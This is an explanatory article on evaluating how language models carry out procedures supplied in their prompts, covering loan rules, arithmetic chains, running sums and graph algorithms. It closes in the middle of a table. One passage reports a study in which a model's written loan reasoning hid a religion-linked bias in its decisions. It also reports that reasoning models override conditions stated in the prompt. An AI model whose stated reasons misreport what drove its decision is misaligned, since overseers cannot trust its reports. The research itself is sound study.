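# Putting a decision algorithm in a language model's prompt to test its reasoning: methods, pitfalls and what the results can show

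## What it means to give a model the algorithm and check its answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. Its developers train it on very large amounts of data rather than writing its rules by hand, and when the model makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its internal units (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The trained model continues a text much as similar texts usually continue. The user supplies the beginning, called the prompt, which may hold a question, some data, a few examples or a page of instructions. Zhou and Sedghi note in *Teaching language models to reason algorithmically* (2023) that a prompt can set the model a new task without changing the model's internal connections.

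Some researchers put a complete procedure in the prompt, such as a sorting method, a formula or a hospital's decision tree. They ask the model to apply it to a case, then compare the model's answer with the reference answer, the one that counts as correct. Adherence is the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer as the procedure. An answer that differs from the procedure's is a deviation, and a deviation is systematic if it recurs in the same direction.

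Models usually do better on problems with many steps when they write out the steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Users can ask for a chain of thought in the prompt, but developers train reasoning models to write a long one unasked. According to *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), developers usually train these models on long worked solutions and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Training rewarded DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, for correct final answers. That kind of reward is the same whether the model used the user's method or another one, which matters when testing the user's method.

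### A loan rule of three lines

Suppose a prompt contains this rule for a bank:

1. Add up the applicant's monthly loan and credit-card payments and divide the total by monthly income.
2. If the result is above 0.40, reject.
3. Otherwise, approve if the applicant has held the current job for at least 12 months, and reject if not.

The applicant earns 4,000 a month. She pays 620 on a car loan, 310 on a credit card, 590 on a student loan and 900 in rent. She has been in her job for 14 months, and last year she missed one card payment. The payments in line 1 come to 1,520, and 1,520 / 4,000 = 0.38, which is under the limit. Fourteen months is long enough. The reference answer is "approve".

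The model answers "reject", and several different errors could produce that same answer. It may have misread line 1 and counted the rent, which gives 2,420 and a ratio of 0.605. It may have read the rule correctly but added wrongly, getting 1,620 instead of 1,520 and a ratio of 0.405, just over the limit. Or the missed payment may have triggered an association learned in training, since texts about lending often pair missed payments with refusals, though no line of this rule mentions them.

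A chain of thought narrows this down somewhat. If the model has written "1,620", it probably made a slip in addition, but habit is harder to spot. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as loan officers on up to 2,500 synthetic applications, and compared decisions on pairs of versions that differed in one respect. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence gave them a minority religion. In one pair with identical finances, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when it rejected the applicant, and wrote that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is small and can't be found by looking at a single applicant. Because the written reasoning looked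 like ordinary loan arithmetic, Arcuschin and colleagues treat the chain of thought as one more output, "not as ground truth about internal computations".

### What can still go wrong

Without the rule in the prompt, the rejection could also be due to the model lacking information about how this bank decides. Supplying the rule removes that explanation. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps, given in the prompt. It infers that, because the model had access to the procedure, failures point to weaknesses in execution, in keeping track of intermediate values or in the way the model generates its output.

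The inference covers only the method, because a model told to divide must still be able to divide. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, found a clear example with models from 2023. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, scored 100% on 26 textbook algorithms written out in plain language, and 0% on four others that needed heavy numerical work such as trigonometric functions. It followed the steps of those four, but guessed any number it could not calculate and continued as if the guess were right. Current models calculate far better, so the 0% score is out of date, but calculation can still fail even when a model follows the method correctly.

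Following an algorithm also requires reading, as with the rent, and judgement whenever a line is open to interpretation. If line 3 asked for "stable employment", 14 months might or might not qualify, and "reject" might not be an error. Some algorithms also require memory for intermediate results. The loan rule barely tests this, because the model needs the total only once, right after calculating it. In the procedures of Panda and colleagues, a step may need a value from as many as seven steps back.

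Output format and length limits can cause failures that have little to do with the procedure. Panda and colleagues tell the model to put its final number between two tags, and they record a response without valid tags as having no answer. A model therefore fails if it finds the right number but leaves off the tags, or if it runs out of room. Zheng and colleagues attribute many of GPT-3.5's zero scores on graph algorithms partly to the limit on how much text it could handle at once.

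The remaining candidate is willingness to follow the rule, which here means whether the model's answer follows the prompt when training favours a different answer, and implies no motive. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense puzzles, shows that models can favour the usual answer when no procedure is supplied. When a car wash is close by, models tend to recommend walking, which is good advice for most short trips, but the car has to be there to be washed. They averaged 40% on questions of this type.

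In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency to favor familiar answers over conditions stated in the prompt. They altered famous puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and calculated the Fibonacci numbers, which answer the original puzzle.

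Jang and colleagues also tried to distinguish cases where a model misread a condition from cases where it understood the condition but failed to apply it. A second language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each chain of thought and judged whether the model had understood the condition. On 34 altered competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B passed this check 82% of the time, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model from the same family. Among the responses that passed, 49% of QwQ-32B's were correct, compared with 59% of Qwen2.5-32B's. These results are consistent with the reasoning model understanding the condition well and then overriding it. However, the margins of error are around seven points either way and the judge can make mistakes, so the evidence is only suggestive.

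### Where the reference answer comes from

A reference executor is a program that runs the supplied procedure exactly and produces the reference answers. For the loan rule, a few lines of code would be enough. The remaining doubt is whether the code and the text in the prompt describe the same procedure. The Python code that Panda and colleagues publish skips any step that raises an error, without warning, and division by zero raises an error in ordinary Python. They deliberately kept such cases in the test to see whether models report them, yet a model that correctly reported an impossible division could fail to match the program's output. Their scoring also rounds to three decimals, so a true answer of 0.0004 and a wrong answer of 0.0001 both become zero and match.

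A reference answer can also come from theory: the probability that a procedure should produce, say, or the choice with the highest expected payoff. For the bank, it would be the decision that earns the most on average, and that depends on a model of who repays. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula that shows how much such references rest on their assumptions. If a model does each step correctly with probability *p*, it gets through *t* steps without error with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. The length of task *H* at which its success rate falls to *s* is then

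*H* ≈ ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

With *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5, the formula gives 69 steps. It assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues use it for illustration and find in their own experiments that accuracy does not stay constant. If a model with 99% accuracy on its first step reaches only 40 steps, at least one assumption has failed, but the result doesn't show which. When the reference is a probability, no single answer can be wrong. If the model is supposed to simulate a fair coin, for example, only a long run of answers can show that it favours one side.

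The third source is people. A bank might treat its loan officers' past decisions as correct, but an officer may have made a mistake or known something that was not in the file. Checking helps, but it takes work. Jang and colleagues had one language model propose 450 altered versions of competition problems and another filter them. A person with mathematical training then reviewed the questions and solutions, and 34 of the 450 were kept. Some of their altered puzzles had several plausible answers, so they added a line asking for the simplest valid solution. Without that line, a model could have lost a point for a sensible reading that the labeller did not share.

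Only comparing the model's answers with those of a reference executor directly measures how well the model follows the algorithm. If the answers were scored against the loan officers' decisions, a model that applied the three lines perfectly would lose a point every time an officer failed to apply them.

### The answer, the steps and the outcome

Most tests score the final answer because it is easy to check, but a right or wrong answer doesn't reliably show whether the intermediate results were correct. Zheng and colleagues scored the two separately for five of their algorithms, with ten cases each. On Knuth-Morris-Pratt, which builds a table and uses it to find a string in a text, GPT-3.5-Turbo built the whole table correctly in eight cases but gave the right final answer in only three. On breadth-first search, which explores a network level by level, it never got every intermediate result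 right but still gave the correct final answer once. Ten cases is very few, but it is enough to show that the two scores can differ.

A program that checks a model's steps may fail to pick out the intermediate values, because models phrase their working in many ways. Zheng and colleagues judged that checking 260 outputs by hand, some 100 lines long, would take a lot of work and still produce errors. They argue that if a model's final answers for a complex algorithm are correct on every case, its steps are very likely correct too, because lucky guesses are rare. That seems right when the answer is a sorted list of ten numbers, but the argument is much weaker for the loan rule, where a coin flip is right half the time.

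Testers also choose where each step begins. Step accuracy is the share of single steps the model does correctly when it starts each one from a correct state. In a rollout, the model continues from its own earlier results, including any errors. Sinha and colleagues count a step in a rollout as correct if the update is right given the value before it, even if that value was already wrong. Scoring only the final answer would give no credit for those steps.

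Following the rule correctly doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The applicant may take the loan and default. "Approve" was still the answer the rule gave, even though the model that rejected her out of habit would have saved the bank money. Sinha and colleagues also note that realistic tasks may have several correct plans, so a model can depart from the one in the prompt and still succeed. In such tasks, low adherence is weak evidence of poor results.

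### What the test is for

Sinha and colleagues give the model the procedure so that they can test execution alone. They define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, execution as carrying out the steps, and knowledge as information about the steps and how to combine them. Their prompts contain both the plan and the knowledge, so the model only has to look up numbers and add them. If it fails on a long run, it has failed at execution, and the result doesn't show whether it could have devised the plan.

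Other researchers want to know whether a model follows the rule it is given. They need diagnostic inputs, which are cases where the supplied rule and a rival rule give different answers, such as the missed card payment in the loan example. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) reports a translation test in which the prompt supplied a meaning for a word, and one of the test's five versions told the model to ignore that meaning. In that version, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still used the supplied meaning in 29% of cases with reasoning off, but in none with reasoning on. By contrast, with reasoning on, the smaller of two Qwen3 models from Alibaba used the supplied meaning in 98.6% of all trials and the larger in 99.6%, so both must have used it almost every time the prompt told them to ignore it. The test required no long calculation, so a model that can reliably carry out hundreds of additions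 may still fail it, and a model that passes may still get the additions wrong.

Still other researchers write the procedure into the prompt to get better answers. This was the aim of algorithmic prompting, a 2022 method described by Zhou and Sedghi that spelled out rules such as carrying in addition. To see whether the procedure helped, researchers run the same test without it as a control and compare the scores. A higher score with the procedure shows that it helped, but not whether the model carried out the steps or the text prompted a method the model had already learned in training.

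## Arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps

In the test by Panda and colleagues, the prompt supplies two numbers, *x* and *y*, and a list of steps. The first two values are S1 = *x* and S2 = *y*. Every step then adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values to make a new one, and the model has to report the last. Here is one of their five-step procedures, worked with *x* = 6 and *y* = 2:

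1. S3 = S1 + S2 = 6 + 2 = 8
2. S4 = S3 − S2 = 8 − 2 = 6
3. S5 = S4 / S2 = 6 / 2 = 3
4. S6 = S5 × S3 = 3 × 8 = 24
5. S7 = S6 − S4 = 24 − 6 = 18

The reference answer is 18. A model that answers 16 has probably read S3 instead of S4 in the last step, because 24 − 8 = 16. That would be a lookup error, with every calculation correct. Miscalculating 3 × 8 as 22 would also give 16, but is less likely.

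The look-back parameter, *k*, limits how far back a step can reach. The step that calculates S*t* uses two different values from the *k* values before it, so with *k* = 3 the last step above can use any two of S4, S5 and S6. Panda and colleagues vary *k* from 1 to 7. With *k* = 1, only one earlier value is available, and their sample prompt suggests that each step combines it with *y*.

Each dataset has 100 examples at each of ten lengths (5, 15, 25, ..., 95 steps). With *k* = 1 there are 25 datasets, from five kinds of input and five kinds of procedure. The inputs are decimals between 0 and 1, integers or decimals from 1 to 10, and integers or decimals from 10 to 100. Four kinds of procedure each use a single operation throughout, and the fifth mixes all four operations. The other 30 datasets use only mixed procedures, with *k* from 2 to 7. The 55 datasets contain 55,000 examples in total.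 The reference executor keeps a list of every intermediate value.

Panda and colleagues ran 15 models that anyone can download, ranging in size from 1.5 billion parameters to 1.1 trillion (Kimi K2.5). Their main score is first-answer accuracy, the share of examples in which the first number between the answer tags is right. Correct-at-any gives credit if any tagged number is right, and the parseable answer rate is the share of outputs that contain a tagged answer. They also count the steps a model writes out, by searching for the word "Step" followed by a number, and compare that count with the number of steps in the procedure.

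### How accuracy fell

Average first-answer accuracy was 63% on 5-step procedures and 20% on 95-step ones. Letting steps use values from up to seven back (*k* = 7), instead of only one (*k* = 1), lowered the average by up to 23.85 percentage points. Besides increasing the distance, this may also give the model more to track. If *y* is always the second number when *k* = 1, the model has to track only one changing value, compared with at least two when *k* is 2 or more.

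Correct-at-any was only about 0.03 points higher than first-answer accuracy, so models hardly ever followed a wrong tagged answer with a right one. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists self-correction after an initial error among the common failures. Neither score counts corrections that a model makes before its first tag.

The parseable answer rate fell by 24.63 points between 5 and 95 steps, according to the text of the paper, while its figures for individual models average 23.8. Missing answers count as errors. So of the 43 additional failures per 100 examples, about 24 had no readable answer and about 19 had a wrong number. The split varies a great deal between models. These six each lost more than 55 points of accuracy (the last two columns give changes in percentage points between 5 and 95 steps):

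| Model | Accuracy over all lengths | Fall in parseable answers | Rise in outputs with too few steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.0% | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.3% | 12.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 38.6% | 4.4 | 53.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 33.8% | 39.9 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 31.0% | 24.5 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 19.7% | 60.8 | 45.8 |

Missing answers could account for most or all of the points that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost. Qwen3-4B-Thinking nearly always gave an answer, so more than 50 of the points it lost were due to wrong numbers.

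Panda and colleagues read the step counts as evidence that errors in long procedures come mainly from incomplete execution rather than incorrect arithmetic. This interpretation doesn't fit gpt-oss-120b, their most accurate model, whose accuracy fell sharply while its step counts barely changed. The model often answers without writing any steps, so there are few to count.

The pattern search also miscounts outputs printed in the paper. Olmo-3-7B-Think works correctly through a five-step procedure but labels the two inputs "Step 1" and "Step 2" and finishes at "Step 7", so the search would count too many steps. On the same procedure, Mistral-7B numbers its lines without the word "Step", so the search would find no steps. Mistral-7B's working correctly reaches 8, but it had already put 12 between the tags. Panda and colleagues argue that such artefacts are unlikely to produce a steady rise with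 length. They are probably right, but it is still unknown how many of the failures come from skipped steps.

### Why a constant error rate does not fit

The simplest account of why accuracy falls with length is the constant-error model, the formula that Sinha and colleagues use for illustration:

accuracy = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

for *n* steps, each done correctly with probability *p*. An accuracy of 63% at 5 steps gives *p* = 0.63<sup>1/5</sup> ≈ 0.912. At 95 steps the prediction is then 0.912<sup>95</sup>, or about 0.015%. The observed 20% is some 1,300 times higher.

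Averaging could explain why models appear to make fewer errors per step in longer procedures. Suppose that a third of the combinations of model and task have *p* = 0.995, the rest have *p* = 0.86, and all of them follow the constant-error model exactly. At 5 steps the two groups score 97.5% and 47%, which averages to 64%. At 95 steps they score 62% and practically zero, which averages to 21%. These averages are close to the published figures even though no error rate has changed, because nearly all of the average at 95 steps comes from the easy combinations.

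If each combination follows the model, its accuracy at 95 steps is its accuracy at 5 steps to the power of 19. An average of 19th powers can't be lower than the 19th power of the average, so mixing combinations with different accuracies always makes average accuracy at 95 steps higher than the model predicts from the average at 5 steps. Accuracy varies widely in Panda and colleagues' data, from 1.5% overall for Mistral-7B to 60% for gpt-oss-120b, and it is almost 35 points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division.

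Some of the 20% accuracy may come from answers reached without carrying out all 95 steps. In the addition datasets, if each step adds *y* to the preceding value, the answer after 95 steps is *x* + 95*y*, which takes one multiplication and one addition. The largest answer in those datasets, 9,560, is consistent with this formula, which gives at most 9,600 for inputs up to 100. The prompt tells models not to optimize steps, but the score doesn't show whether they did. Addition makes up 5 of the 55 datasets, so this shortcut could account for up to 9 of the 20 percentage points. With longer look-backs, some steps don't affect the answer. One published example calculates S6 but never uses it, so a model could get S6 wrong and still answer correctly.

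A proper test of the constant-error model examines one language model and one task at a time. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* with GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models. In one task, the language model replaces every letter of a string with the next letter of a short alphabet. In the others, it adds long integers or multiplies strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. Accuracy fell faster than *p*<sup>*n*</sup> on all 19 curves, the opposite of what Panda and colleagues' average shows. It stayed close to perfect and then dropped steeply, with the halfway point between 7 and 344 positions, depending on the model and task.

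The constant-error model also fails for single language models, but here because it overestimates accuracy on long tasks. Accuracy would drop this way if errors caused further errors, or if the per-step error rate depended on the task's total length from the start. Four different two-parameter curves fit the data about equally well. Hou and colleagues also put ten problems in each prompt, so the amount of text grew ten times as fast as the length they report.

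In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a mechanism. A language model produces each token (a word or piece of a word) by weighing the tokens before it, a process known as attention. They suppose that small errors in this weighing add up over the text and that a wrong token appears once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: *r*, a noise rate, and *q*, roughly the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For *q* = 2 it reduces to

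accuracy = 1 − *e*<sup>−1/(*rc*²)</sup>,

where *c* is the length of the task. If accuracy is 50% at length 50, this gives 94% at length 25 and 16% at length 100. The constant-error model would give 71% and 25%.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in nearly all cases, including the three tasks whose prompts contained the algorithm, one of which was the Tower of Hanoi. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but fitted once the prompt required a digit-by-digit method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that, without this instruction, the model switches methods depending on the length of the numbers.

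They conclude that accuracy falls on long tasks because noise accumulates, not because reasoning breaks down. The formula's fit to the data makes a gradual process more plausible than a sudden inability. It is weaker evidence that the noise comes from attention, since a version of the formula in which errors accumulate more slowly fits about as well.

### What else changes as procedures get longer

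Besides having more steps, Panda and colleagues' longer procedures can involve very large or very small numbers. In the multiplication datasets, the largest answer is 1.43 × 10<sup>190</sup>. Rounding to three decimals before comparing answers gives no leeway on a number that size, so a model that gets only the first ten digits right still fails. Division can magnify rounding errors in small numbers. If a model shortens 0.012345 to 0.012 in its working and then divides 1 by it, it gets 83.3 instead of 81.0. The prompt asks for exact intermediate values but doesn't specify how many decimals to write, and few long divisions terminate.

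To check whether the size of the numbers explains the decline, Panda and colleagues compared the typical size of the reference answer for correct and incorrect responses. The pattern differed by model, and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were more accurate when the answer was larger. One of Raju and Netrapalli's tasks provides better evidence. The model repeatedly multiplies a value by one number and adds another, and accuracy fell with length even though every value stayed between −9 and 9. So number size can't be the whole explanation in general, though it may account for much of the gap between operations in Panda and colleagues' data.

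Rounding can also make long procedures easier. With inputs between 0 and 1 and *y* as the multiplier at every step, a 95-step product is below 0.0005 in at least 92% of cases. These products round to zero, so a model that guesses zero is marked correct. Only one dataset in 55 has this problem, but the effect grows with length and counteracts the decline in accuracy that the test is meant to measure.

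When a step divides by zero, the reference executor skips it and records no value. It then skips any later step that needs that value. If every step depends on the one before, the executor calculates nothing after the failed division, and the last number on its list comes from an earlier step. Panda and colleagues don't report how many examples this flaw affects.

Longer procedures also make prompts longer. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) separates the two effects in a different task, in which eight models judge whether a statement follows from a set of logical rules. Accuracy fell towards chance once a proof needed more than ten steps. Adding steps alone and adding text alone lowered accuracy by comparable amounts. Panda and colleagues did not vary the two separately, so part of the decline they found may come from the models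 having more text to search.

The prompt also gives conflicting instructions. It requires the model to show every intermediate step but also to output only the tagged answer. It illustrates the answer format with the number 42, and in one published example Olmo-3-7B-Think answers 42 where the reference answer is 8. The paper also prints a passage in which the same model works through that procedure correctly. Olmo's overall accuracy was 2%, which may reflect how it handled this prompt more than its ability to do arithmetic.

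The 24 points of missing answers may also have a mundane cause, which is that models repeated the same passage until they ran out of tokens. The models ran at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable next token, with an initial limit of 32,768 tokens. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) used nearly the same settings to test seven downloadable reasoning models on programming tasks. Many outputs reached the limit before the model began its answer, and 94% of those contained a loop. Panda and colleagues reran outputs that hit the limit without a correct answer, using a higher limit, but at temperature 0 a rerun should produce the same text, and a loop would continue.

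This explanation is plausible for some models but has not been demonstrated. Most of the models Twist and colleagues tested rarely reached the token limit when predicting the output of a short program, a task closer to the arithmetic test. Olmo, which appears in both studies, gave parseable answers slightly more often on long arithmetic procedures than on short ones.

Each model was run only once per setting. The published margins of error, at most 0.43 points, account only for the choice of examples, not for how much the scores would change with a reworded prompt or a higher temperature. None of the 15 models is a commercial frontier system.

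### Procedures with branches, and later models

The arithmetic procedures run straight from top to bottom, but ordinary programs also repeat steps and choose between them. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (April 2026) tested whether this makes programs harder for models to execute in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* They gave 14 models short Python functions with an input and asked for the output. They then counted the decisions in each run, treating every pass through a loop and every condition checked as a decision.

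Average accuracy was 58.5% on runs with at most one decision and 33.7% on runs with 28 to 613 decisions. Accuracy rose a little between 5 and 15 decisions, so the decline wasn't steady. The groups also contain different programs, with 462 in the lowest group and 75 in the highest, so the programs with many decisions may be harder for other reasons.

Gemini 3 Pro was the exception. Its accuracy did not fall as the number of decisions increased, and its correct answers tended to involve more decisions than its wrong ones. But it was right 99.3% of the time, with only about 50 errors in some 7,500 predictions, so that pattern could come from a few odd programs. The result does show that a strong model can handle a short function that involves hundreds of decisions.

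GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99% on the functions' original inputs. When Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs slightly but kept the programs the same, GPT-5.2 fell to 80%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. The original inputs come from a public benchmark, so familiarity with it could explain the drop, but the researchers didn't test that. They used each provider's default settings and asked for the answer without extra text, so the models may not all have reasoned to the same extent before answering.

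In their tests, some altered inputs made the program stop with an error, and GPT-5.2 correctly named the error in only 15% of those cases. This rose to 81% after they added an instruction and an example about errors to the prompt. The result is directly relevant to division by zero, because Panda and colleagues' prompt never mentions that a division may be impossible and asks for a final result between tags. A model that gives a number for a division by zero may just be following the format.

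The closest evidence for newer models is from October 2026. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) made 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each case has one input that leads to a shorter run and another that leads to a longer one. One program runs its loop 5 times on the first input and 1,002 times on the second. The models could not run code. With reasoning set to high, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.0% of the shorter runs right and 77.0% of the longer ones. The smallest model, Qwen3.8-27B, fell from 82.0% to 44.2%.

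GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question in that setting, so missing answers explain none of its decline. Chen and colleagues also report all scores with and without missing answers counted as errors, and the models rank the same either way. The reasoning setting made a bigger difference than the length of the procedure. Across all questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% with reasoning set to high and 25.2% with it off.

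They also asked for the values of certain variables partway through the longer run. GPT-5.6 Sol got 65.5% of these right, compared with 77.0% for the final output of the same run, though the two questions used slightly different versions of the program and different answer formats. Across all settings, running the same Python programs on the longer input turned 528 correct answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into correct ones. Besides adding steps, the longer input can lead to larger numbers, other branches and a longer answer, so Chen and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the number of steps alone.

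## Running sums and graph searches: does one error cause the next?

If each mistake made the next one more likely, accuracy on a long procedure would fall faster than a constant error rate predicts. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names one or more words. The model looks up their values, adds them to a running total and reports the new total between answer tags.

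In their sample prompt, *alarm* is worth 88, *coach* −31 and *doubt* −64. With one word per turn, three turns go like this:

| Turn | Word | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 0 + 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | 88 − 31 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | 57 − 64 | −7 |

Suppose the model wrongly answers 67 in turn 2 and then answers 3 in turn 3. It has added −64 correctly to a wrong total, so turn 3 still counts as correct under turn accuracy. Under task accuracy, the share of runs without any mistake so far, the run counts as failed from turn 2 onwards. If the model instead answers 13 in turn 3, it has made a second mistake, and the experiment tests whether the first mistake made the second more likely.

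### How far the models got

Sinha and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the task accuracy of the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. If a model had a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right, its task accuracy would not fall below 50% until turn 69.

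The first turn is an easy baseline because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. From the second turn on, it also has to add. The models were nearly perfect at lookup and at adding two numbers when each was tested separately. When the user supplied the numbers and the model only had to keep the running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined much more when the model also had to look up the numbers. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from updating the total while also looking up the next number.

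Format errors generally made up around 10% of answers. The share was higher for Qwen3-8B, which wrote sums such as "39 + 51 = 90" inside the answer tags. This counted as an error because the test forbade written working.

Earlier mistakes can't explain why task accuracy fell below 50% so soon, because a run stops counting as correct at its first mistake, and its history contains no mistakes before then. If errors do cause more errors, they lower turn accuracy after the first mistake.

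### Why small gains in accuracy matter

Sinha and colleagues call the length at which task accuracy drops below a threshold, usually 50%, the horizon length. Under the constant-error model, for a step accuracy *p* close to 1, it is

*H* ≈ 0.693 / (1 − *p*).

Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. At 99.5% step accuracy a model gets through 138 steps instead of 69, and at 99.9% it gets through 693. The "illusion of diminishing returns" in the paper's title is that going from 99% to 99.9% would look like a negligible improvement on a benchmark of single-step questions, although the model could now complete tasks ten times as long.

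The argument assumes that step accuracy is constant. If the chance of an error instead rose in proportion to the number of steps already taken, halving that chance at every step would lengthen the horizon by about 41% (a factor of √2) rather than doubling it, so small gains in step accuracy would still matter, but less.

The experiments support the general idea. Larger models lasted for more turns, even where smaller ones were nearly perfect on the first. Written working made a much bigger difference than size. In another test, Sinha and colleagues put many words into a single turn and looked for the most words a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These are all 2025 models, so the figures show how much models differed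 then, not what current ones can do.

If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at each word, 80% accuracy on 2,176 words would mean about one error in 9,750 steps. But numbers can be added in any order or in groups, so the model may not have worked through 2,176 steps in sequence. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to multiply in parallel. The pattern was similar. Without written working, even the largest models they tried failed to multiply two matrices, and reasoning helped a great deal.

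### Putting mistakes into the history

In an ordinary run, later turns come after more mistakes but also after more text, so a decline could be due to either. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by editing the conversation:

1. They replace the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, and choose what share of them is wrong.
2. They ask the model for its next answer and score it.
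3. They repeat this with other shares of wrong answers and compare accuracy at the same turn, usually turn 100.

Every version has the same number of turns, so conversation length can't explain a difference between them. A version with no wrong answers shows how much accuracy the model loses from length alone.

At turn 100, accuracy was below its starting level even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history, so larger models cope better with length, at least over 100 turns. But they too lost accuracy as mistakes were added to the history.

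Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same training that lets models benefit from a few worked examples in a prompt. Models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, so a history of wrong totals may work like a set of examples of how to get the sum wrong.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Removing the chains of thought from earlier turns may also have helped, by making the model approach each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found that the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

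That observation is hard to reconcile with the definition of turn accuracy. A model that ignores its earlier totals has to add up all 100 words again, which gives the true total. Under turn accuracy, that answer counts as an error whenever the last total in the edited history was wrong. So either the reasoning models did use the last total, or Sinha and colleagues compared answers with the true total in this experiment. If they also used the true total for the other models, a model that correctly added −64 to a wrong total would have been marked wrong. Part of the apparent self-conditioning would then be old errors carried forward.

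Chain-of-thought prompting, without the training that reasoning models receive, did not remove the effect in Gemma 3. This result is less certain because the working is hard to edit. If researchers change only the final number, the working above it contradicts the answer, and the model may respond to the contradiction. Sinha and colleagues used a program to generate working that matched the answer, but that replaces the model's own style with another. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that changes of style alone can make it harder for a model to recover.

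Reasoning models can also recover from an error in the chain of thought they are writing. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they often gave the right final answer after researchers planted a mistake there. The models may have detected the mistake, or they may have reached the answer without using the text that contained it. To distinguish these possibilities, one variant of the experiment hides the original question, so the model has only the corrupted working to use.

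Sinha and colleagues also tested ways to reduce errors. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns improved its accuracy, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. With fewer turns, the model sees fewer earlier mistakes but also less text, so either change could explain the improvement. Asking models to check their previous total before each turn helped Gemma 3 early on, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. The reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

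### Graph algorithms, one action at a time

*Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (Podstawski, 2026) approaches the problem with graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. It uses breadth-first search and five other algorithms. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before turning back. Greedy coloring gives neighboring points different colors. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from a starting point, while Prim's and Borůvka's algorithms find the set of lines with the smallest total length that connects every point.

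The test used 150 graphs of 20 to 30 points, and a run took about 25 steps. At each step, the prompt described the graph and the algorithm's current state, and the model wrote one action, such as the next line to select. A program then carried out the action and put the new state into the next prompt. Each prompt therefore contained all the information the model needed, without a list of its earlier answers.

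Podstawski measured step accuracy from correct states and compared it with how often free rollouts were complete. A rollout counts as complete if its final answer matches the reference answer. He also recorded where failed rollouts first went wrong. In a third kind of run, a program replaced every wrong action with the right one, and he counted the replacements.

The results below are for Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, after fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task). The last column is the share of complete rollouts expected if the error rate were constant, calculated from the step accuracy and the average number of steps.

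| Algorithm | Step accuracy | Complete rollouts | First error in failed rollouts (step) | Corrections per run | Constant-error prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 97.3% | 10.3 | 0.03 | 97% |
| Depth-first search | 99.8% | 96.0% | 17.0 | 0.04 | 96% |
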